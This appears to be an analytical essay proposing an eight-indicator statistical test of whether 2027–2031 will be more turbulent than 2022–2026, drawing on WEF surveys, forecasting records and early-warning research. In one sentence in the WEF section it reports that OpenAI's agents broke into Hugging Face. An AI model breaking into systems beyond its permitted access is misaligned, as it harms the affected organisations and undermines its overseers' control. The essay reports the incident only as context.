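In the only large survey with a direct question about turbulence, the World Economic Forum asks academics, executives, officials and others in its network for their "outlook for the world" over the next two and ten years. They can answer calm, stable, unsettled, turbulent or stormy. "Turbulent" means upheavals and an elevated risk of global catastrophes, and "stormy" means that those catastrophes are looming.

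The table gives the share who chose one of the last two answers. The figures come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), Elsner, Atkinson and Zahidi (2025), in *Global Risks Report 2025*, and the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

| Edition | Turbulent or stormy over two years, % | Turbulent or stormy over ten years, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30 | 63 |
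| 2025 | 36 | 62 |
| 2026 | 50 | 57 |

About 900 people answered the outlook question for the 2026 edition, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 14-point rise in the two-year figure, though it could much more plausibly explain the 5-point fall in the ten-year figure. Neither horizon matches 2027–2031, because people answered in August and September 2025, so the two-year outlook ends in 2027 and the ten-year outlook ends in 2035.

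The table can't include earlier editions because they asked the question differently. The 2022 edition asked about the next three years instead of two. The 2023 edition asked about two years, but its five answers were worded differently. World Economic Forum figures show that 82 per cent chose one of the two most volatile answers that year, but one of these was "consistently volatile", which is much milder than an elevated risk of catastrophe. The drop to 30 per cent a year later is therefore probably due more to the new wording than to changes in the world.

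The question also covers more than AI. When the World Economic Forum asked about separate kinds of risk for the 2026 edition, nearly two-thirds of respondents thought the geopolitical outlook for the next two years was turbulent or stormy. Technology worried them less, and 32 per cent called its two-year outlook calm or stable. They ranked harm from AI 30th of 33 risks over two years but 5th over ten. They therefore expected most of the near-term turbulence to come from wars and trade disputes. They gave these answers ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the next edition may show whether the break-in changed their minds.

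### Measuring surprise

Forecast surprise is how improbable an outcome was according to the forecasts made before it. It can be calculated as

surprise = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The unit is the bit. An outcome with a probability of 50 per cent carries a surprise of 1 bit, the same as one coin toss, and an outcome with a probability of 25 per cent carries 2 bits. Something the forecaster thought certain carries none.

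The AI Futures Project's November post reports a large surprise. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026. If that happened, the surprise was more than 4.6 bits, somewhat more than for a fair coin landing heads four times in a row.

But the group inferred the 1.7 from METR's estimates, which are uncertain enough that the true figure could be well below that. If there is an even chance that the true figure reached 1.7, the surprise is either about 4.6 bits or less than 0.1 bits, and its expected value is about 2.4 bits.

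Even a confirmed miss would prove little by itself. Events that a good forecaster gives a 4 per cent chance should happen one time in 25. If that forecaster makes 25 independent forecasts of this kind, the chance of at least one miss is 64 per cent (1 − 0.96²⁵), and people are more likely to write about a miss than about the forecasts that were right.

Averaging surprise over many questions gives a better measure. Suppose a forecaster gives 90 per cent to each of 50 events. If 45 happen, the expected number, the average surprise is 0.47 bits. If only 35 happen, it is 1.10 bits, which is worse than answering "50 per cent" to everything. Chance typically shifts the average by about 0.13 bits with 50 independent questions and by about 0.30 bits with ten.

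Average surprise can be compared between two periods only if the questions are equally hard and the forecasters answer them equally far ahead. Forecasting a month ahead instead of a year ahead would reduce surprise even if events were just as disorderly. The questions also need to cover different subjects. If AI progress stopped in 2028, forecasts of benchmark scores, chip sales and AI companies' revenue would all be wrong for the same reason and, like incidents with a shared cause, should count only once.

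### Misses in both directions

Forecasters have often underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave an average probability of 2.3 per cent to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, a surprise of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) judges from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

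Predictions about jobs have tended to fail the other way. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training new ones. Hospitals went on to hire more radiologists. Hinton gave no probability, but if "completely obvious" meant 95 per cent, his surprise was 4.3 bits. He later said he had been thinking only of reading images, which is one part of the job.

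In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. American unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, after the early end of his range, but the range runs until May 2030.

Metaculus users have revised their AI forecasts in both directions. At the beginning of 2022, their median date for weakly general AI was around 2040. By 2023 it was about 2026, and it later slipped to August 2028. Their date for the first general AI system also slipped, from about 2031 in early 2025 to October 2032. These later dates are revisions rather than misses, and even when a median date passes without the event, the surprise is only 1 bit, because the forecasters had given that outcome a 50% chance.

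*AI 2027* also has a mixed record. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that the scenario's authors estimated AI's speed-up of work at only 17 per cent of what they had predicted for that date. Revenue at the leading laboratories had reached 80 per cent of the prediction, and one reply noted that revenue had since passed it. By November the authors thought that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's effect may have grown that fast, or it may be that nobody can yet measure the effect well enough to tell whether the scenario is early or late.

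Forecasters seem to have most often underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much and how soon it would change workplaces. This fits the slow adoption that people who see AI as a normal technology expect. But these are only a few well-known cases, not a representative sample.

### Disagreement is not turbulence

The gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2050 shows only that people don't know what will happen, so it isn't evidence of a turbulent future. Before 1 January 2000, experts disagreed widely about how badly computers would fail because they stored years as two digits, and the day passed with few problems. In December 2019, economists' forecasts for 2020 were close together, and the pandemic made nearly all of them wrong.

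Disagreement doesn't even capture all of the uncertainty. For a group of forecasters with equal weight,

total variance = average variance within forecasts + variance between their means.

Suppose one economist expects unemployment of 4 per cent in 2031 and another expects 10 per cent, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance within their forecasts is 1 and the variance between them is 9, for a total of 10. Two economists who both expect 7 per cent, each with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, have about the same total variance, but none of it comes from disagreement between them.

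Disagreement among forecasters can also distort measured surprise. If one forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance and another gives it 10 per cent, their average surprise is 1.7 bits whether or not the event happens. If researchers average the two probabilities first, the group's forecast is 50 per cent and its surprise is 1 bit. Researchers should score the pooled forecast in both periods. Otherwise, a more divided panel in 2027–2031 would make the world look less predictable than it was.

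A forecast can miss by a wide margin even in a calm period. If AI progress stalled in 2027 and firms had several years to absorb the models they already had, Kokotajlo would be badly wrong, and most people's lives might change less than anyone expected.

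## A test for 2027 to 2031

A fair test needs several indicators, because a large forecast miss, a jump in benchmark scores or one bad year for cyberattacks would prove little by itself. Researchers have to decide in advance which values would count for the claim and which against it. The test below is a proposal, not an established standard. Its thresholds are partly judgements, and other researchers could reasonably choose different ones if they do so before January 2027.

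### The eight indicators

| Indicator | Source | Baseline, 2022–2026 | Signal for more turbulence | Signal against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability steps | Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About 12 points a year since March 2023 | 22 points a year or more | 12 points a year or less |
| Adoption change | Share of US working hours that involve generative AI | None for the full period, as the surveys began in 2024; stand-in: log-odds up 0.38 a year | About half of hours by August 2031 | 27% of hours or less by August 2031 |
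| Occupational churn | Current Population Survey, about 20 groups | Ready in early 2027 | At least 50% above baseline | At or below baseline, with no sharp rise in unemployment |
| Institutional lag | Share of serious AI incidents that get a substantive response within a year | Ready at the end of 2027 | Share falls by more than 20 points | Share rises by more than 20 points |
| Framework breakdowns | Breakdowns per framework-year, from a list fixed before 2027 | None yet; the best-known cases are a poor sample | A rise too large for chance to produce more than 1 time in 20 | At or below baseline, with no fewer binding promises |
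| Severe incidents | Press and agency records, counted by cause | None yet; the five years need one shared definition | At least double | At or below baseline |
| Co-movement | Months when three or more of five series are alarming | Ready in early 2027; chance alone gives about two | Six or more, and above baseline | At or below baseline |
| Forecast surprise | Pooled forecasts on at least 50 questions | None yet; archived forecasts could supply it | At least 0.4 bits above baseline | At or below baseline |

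The capability and adoption signals both require about one and a half times the recent pace. For forecast surprise, the threshold of 0.4 bits is roughly twice the gap that chance typically produces between two sets of 50 questions (√2 × 0.13 ≈ 0.18).

The test for co-movement could use these five series: each month's highest VIX close, the newspaper index of policy uncertainty, announced job cuts, severe incidents, and the gain in the best ECI score.

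Researchers also need to fix their method of calculation in advance, so that nobody can choose one in 2032 to get the result they want. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling), depending on analysis choices.

The capability indicator can miss progress because Epoch can score only the models it has access to, and Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer in its unreleased models. METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If laboratories hold back their best models for longer after 2026, the index will show a slowdown that hasn't happened. Outside evaluators could correct for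 this by publishing the date when each model finished training.

### How to combine them

The claim passes if at least seven of the eight indicators show more turbulence than in the baseline and at least four of them reach their signal. It fails if at least four give the signal against it. Any other result leaves it undecided.

Turbulence is more than speed, so the test requires seven, which can't be reached unless co-movement or forecast surprise (or both) rises. Fast, orderly progress that everyone predicted would therefore fail the test.

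If each indicator were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, six or more would rise 14 per cent of the time (37 of the 256 combinations) and seven or more 3.5 per cent of the time (9 of 256). But the indicators are not independent. A long failure at a large cloud company, for instance, could add a severe incident, contribute to an alarming month and surprise forecasters.

The table compares independent indicators with indicators that follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5 with one another. In the second case, every number of rises from zero to eight is equally likely. The last row assumes each indicator has a one-in-six chance of reaching its signal when nothing has really changed.

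| Result | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more rise | 14% | 33% |
| Seven or more rise | 3.5% | 22% |
| All eight rise | 0.4% | 11% |
| Four or more reach their signal | 3% | 13% |

With correlations that strong, even eight rises out of eight would be only suggestive. Requiring four large rises lowers the chance of a false pass, but that chance could still be as high as 13 per cent. Researchers should estimate the correlations from the baseline and publish the resulting false-pass rate with the verdict.

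Capability also has a better than even chance of rising, because the ECI only has to keep its present pace to beat the baseline average. If it is certain to rise, and the other indicators are still treated as independent coin flips, the chance that seven or more indicators rise goes up from 3.5 to 6.3 per cent.

The rule can also miss real turbulence. If each indicator had an 80 per cent chance of rising, seven or more would rise only about half the time. Requiring only six would raise the detection rate to 80 per cent but quadruple the false alarms. The stricter rule seems better for a claim that people have made in every decade.

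Researchers can't finish the test before early 2033, because they have to follow incidents from December 2031 for a year. They can publish interim results, but stopping the test at the first striking one would make it more likely to pass by chance.

### The average or the latest level

"More turbulent than 2022–2026" can mean more turbulent than the average of that period or than the end of it. For an indicator that rose throughout that period, the average is much easier to exceed.

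For example, if METR's figure of 1.9 applies to Anthropic's progress in the year from October 2025, the average rate over that year and the preceding 19 months was about 1.35 times the earlier rate ((19 × 1 + 12 × 1.9) / 31). If Anthropic progressed at 1.5 times the earlier rate throughout 2027–2031, that would be faster than the average but slower than the latest rate.

The VIX, a measure of market anxiety, could give the opposite result. It closed above 30 in eight months of 2022 but in two months of the next three years. Ten such months in 2027–2031 would be fewer than in 2022–2026 but three times the yearly rate of 2023–2025.

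The comparison with the 2022–2026 average should decide the claim, because the claim is about two five-year periods. Researchers should then repeat the count with 2026 alone as the baseline wherever one year provides enough data. If the claim passes only the first comparison, turbulence has settled at a high level. Passing both would mean that turbulence was still increasing when the baseline period ended. Accepting a pass on either comparison would give the claim two chances, so researchers have to fix the order of the comparisons now.

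### Separating AI from wars, pandemics and tariffs

A war or a new pandemic could push several indicators past their thresholds without any help from AI. One way to estimate AI's share is to compare groups that AI affects to different degrees but that face the same other shocks:

effect of AI = change in the exposed group − change in the unexposed group.

If a trade war cuts employment by 4 per cent in every occupation, and occupations exposed to AI lose 12 per cent in total, the other 8 percentage points count as AI's effect in this comparison.

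This works better the more alike the two groups are in other respects. A shock to a whole firm, such as a tariff on its products, should hurt its programmers and its warehouse staff alike, so it can't easily explain a gap between them. An earlier version of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for such shocks and still found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations.

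The result depends heavily on which groups are compared. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 for exposure and compared employment in 2017–19 with 2023–26. For each extra point of exposure, men's employment grew by 6.3 per cent and women's by 0.2 per cent. Exposure went with job growth among men of all ages but with job losses among the young. Both findings can be true, and Pew warns that other changes between the two periods may have contributed.

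Researchers also have to decide how to define exposure. Edlich and Slok used records of what people do with Claude instead of expert guesses about what AI could do. Usage records are more realistic, but usage can respond to the job market, for example when a firm that can't find staff turns to AI. Either way, researchers need to freeze the classification before 2027. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) would be a convenient official starting point.

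The same method works for countries. If two countries sell similar goods to the same customers but use AI at different rates, a trade dispute should affect them about equally, while AI should affect the heavier user more. To test for institutional lag, researchers could compare how quickly officials respond to AI incidents and to dangerous cars or medicines. If officials became slower at both, the likely cause would be overworked governments rather than AI.

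Such comparisons have several weaknesses:

- They cancel out anything that affects both groups equally. If AI shares crashed and the recession cut employment by 5 per cent everywhere, the estimated effect of AI would be zero.
- They can count one move twice. If 100 of 1,000 workers in an exposed sector moved to an unexposed sector of the same size, one would shrink by 10 per cent and the other would grow by 10 per cent. The estimate would be a 20-point loss, although nobody was out of work.
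- They treat AI and other shocks as separate, but a war can speed up military use of AI, and AI-assisted cyberattacks can worsen a war.
- They find effects only in the outcomes that researchers measure. The economist Daron Acemoglu told CNBC that he expects AI to affect American wages more than employment, Black Enterprise reports, and none of the eight indicators measures wages.

Asking employers is no substitute, because companies often combine AI projects with ordinary cost-cutting, as Business Today notes.

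### Earlier periods

Comparing 2027–2031 only with 2022–2026, an unusual baseline, can't show whether it is exceptional by longer-term standards. The best reference periods are the five consecutive five-year windows from 1997–2001 to 2017–2021. They include the internet boom and crash, the financial crisis and the start of the pandemic, as well as the quieter years from 2012 to 2016. Using all five avoids selecting only the crises or only the calm years.

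Three of the eight indicators have usable series that long, at least in part. The Current Population Survey covers the job mix, but its occupation codes have changed several times, so the occupation groups must be broad. The VIX starts in 1990 and the newspaper index of policy uncertainty in 1985, which allows a reduced version of the co-movement indicator. For forecast surprise, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters has covered the American economy since 1968, but it doesn't cover technology.

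Adding the baseline and the test period makes seven windows. If nothing distinguished them, each would have a one-in-seven chance of ranking first on a given indicator, so a first place for 2027–2031 on job churn alone would be weak evidence.

Some series go back further. Census records allow comparisons of churn with the decades from 1940 to 1970, but only over ten years at a time, and daily share prices cover the Great Depression. The other five indicators have no equivalent even in 1997, because they track newer developments such as chatbot use and AI safety policies. Researchers could substitute the spread of personal computers for AI adoption, but that would compare two technologies instead of two periods. At most, the test could show that 2027–2031 was the most turbulent period since 1997 for jobs, markets and economic forecasts, a much narrower claim than Gates's, which covers "human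 history".

### Can statistics warn of a break?

Some systems seem to change in recognizable ways before they shift abruptly. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed evidence from lakes, the climate, the brain and financial markets. Their main idea is that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point, much as a marble takes longer to roll back to the centre of a bowl that is getting flatter. The next disturbance then arrives before the system has recovered from the last one. In a simple model,

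next deviation = α × present deviation + new shock,

where α is the fraction of a deviation that remains one step later. If the shocks have variance σ², the deviations have variance σ² / (1 − α²). When α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance nearly quadruples, even though the shocks are no larger than before. Slow recovery, a stronger link between one reading and the next (autocorrelation) and rising variance are therefore possible warnings. Scheffer and colleagues add that the parts of a system may also start to move together.

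An experiment on a whole lake supports the theory. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that researchers added top predators over three years to destabilize the lake's food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

Evidence from history is harder to trust. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population in conditions that never changed, so no tipping point was approaching. In 266 runs, the population collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation had often risen before these collapses, because a series of chance declines long enough to destroy a population looks much like the slow recovery from disturbances expected near a tipping point. Someone who tests a warning statistic only on famous collapses will therefore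 think it works better than it does. A method based on an explicit model of an approaching tipping point gave no false alarms in the 266 runs, though they warn that it may not be immune to the problem.

Their later comment, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), suggests that collapses due purely to chance may never be detectable in advance. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that the usual signals can also be absent before other collapses, even in fairly simple ecological models. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, found false alarms too, in kinds of system that always produce warning signals but never tip. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash, but also on seven occasions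 when no crash followed.

AI indicators are poorly suited to these methods. The theory describes disturbances around a stable state, but AI capability and adoption keep growing. Researchers would first have to remove the trend, and the result depends on how they do it. The series are also too short. In one example from Scheffer and colleagues, autocorrelation rises from 0.76 to 0.90 near the tipping point. With 20 quarterly readings, each estimate would have a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.15, so a rise of that size could not be reliably distinguished from sampling error.

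Checking an indicator more often produces more false alarms. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* treats a reading as a possible signal when it falls outside the 95 per cent range of the indicator's history. If 20 independent quarterly readings each have a 5 per cent chance of falling outside that range, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

Early-warning statistics should therefore not count toward the test's result. Recovery times are still worth recording where daily data exist. In November 2026, for example, the VIX fell by a third within a week of its peak. If volatility took months to fall after similar shocks in 2029, or companies took much longer to restore services after an outage, that would suggest the markets or companies had less capacity to absorb the next shock.

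### Three paths to 2031

The table shows what two of the indicators would look like if AI kept accelerating, if it spread slowly, or if its development slowed. The figures are illustrative and based on the test's thresholds. ECI gains are measured from the end of 2026.

| Indicator and date | Continued acceleration | Slow diffusion | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI gain by end of 2027 | 22 points or more | About 15 | Under 12 |
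| ECI gain by end of 2029 | 66 points or more | About 45 | Under 36 |
| ECI gain by end of 2031 | 110 points or more | About 75 | Under 60 |
| Working hours with AI, end of 2027 | 10.7% | 8.5% | 8.5% or less |
| Working hours with AI, end of 2029 | 27% | 17% | 17% or less |
| Working hours with AI, end of 2031 | 54% | 30% | 30% or less |

**Continued acceleration.** By the end of 2027, the clearest evidence should come from the laboratories, because Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of this below 50 per cent but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Companies would probably cross more of their own safety thresholds and rewrite more of their policies, but national job figures might still look ordinary. By the end of 2029, employment should be falling behind among experienced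 as well as young workers in exposed occupations, and officials should be responding to a smaller share of incidents. By 2031, churn would be at least 50 per cent above the baseline and the claim would probably pass. If none of the changes expected by 2029 had appeared by then, this path would be hard to defend.

**Slow diffusion.** A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs contrasts "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, with "the patient", who expect it to displace and assist workers gradually. If the patient are right, models will be much better by the end of 2027, but most workplaces will look much as they did in 2026. The EU's duties for high-risk AI would begin on schedule in December 2027 and August 2028, and regulators should be enforcing them by the end of 2029. By 2031, churn would be close to its baseline, and many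 predictions about jobs would again have proved too early. The claim would probably fail or stay undecided, even with record capability gains. That wouldn't refute the alarmed, because their decade runs until about 2036.

**Slowdown.** A deliberate slowdown would look very different from a forced one. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. On a path like that, compulsory waiting periods and longer gaps between record-setting models should appear by the end of 2027. By 2029, governments would need inspectors who can verify that no one is secretly training a forbidden model. By 2031, capability gains would be small, but adoption could continue because firms would still be learning to use the models they already had.

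A crash in AI shares, a war that cut off the supply of chips, or a shortage of electricity could force AI development to slow. The first sign would be cancelled data centres, perhaps in 2027, and unemployment and strained public budgets would follow by 2029. The capability measure would count against the claim that 2027–2031 is more turbulent, but the rule requires only seven of the eight measures to rise. The claim could therefore pass even if AI had nearly stopped improving.
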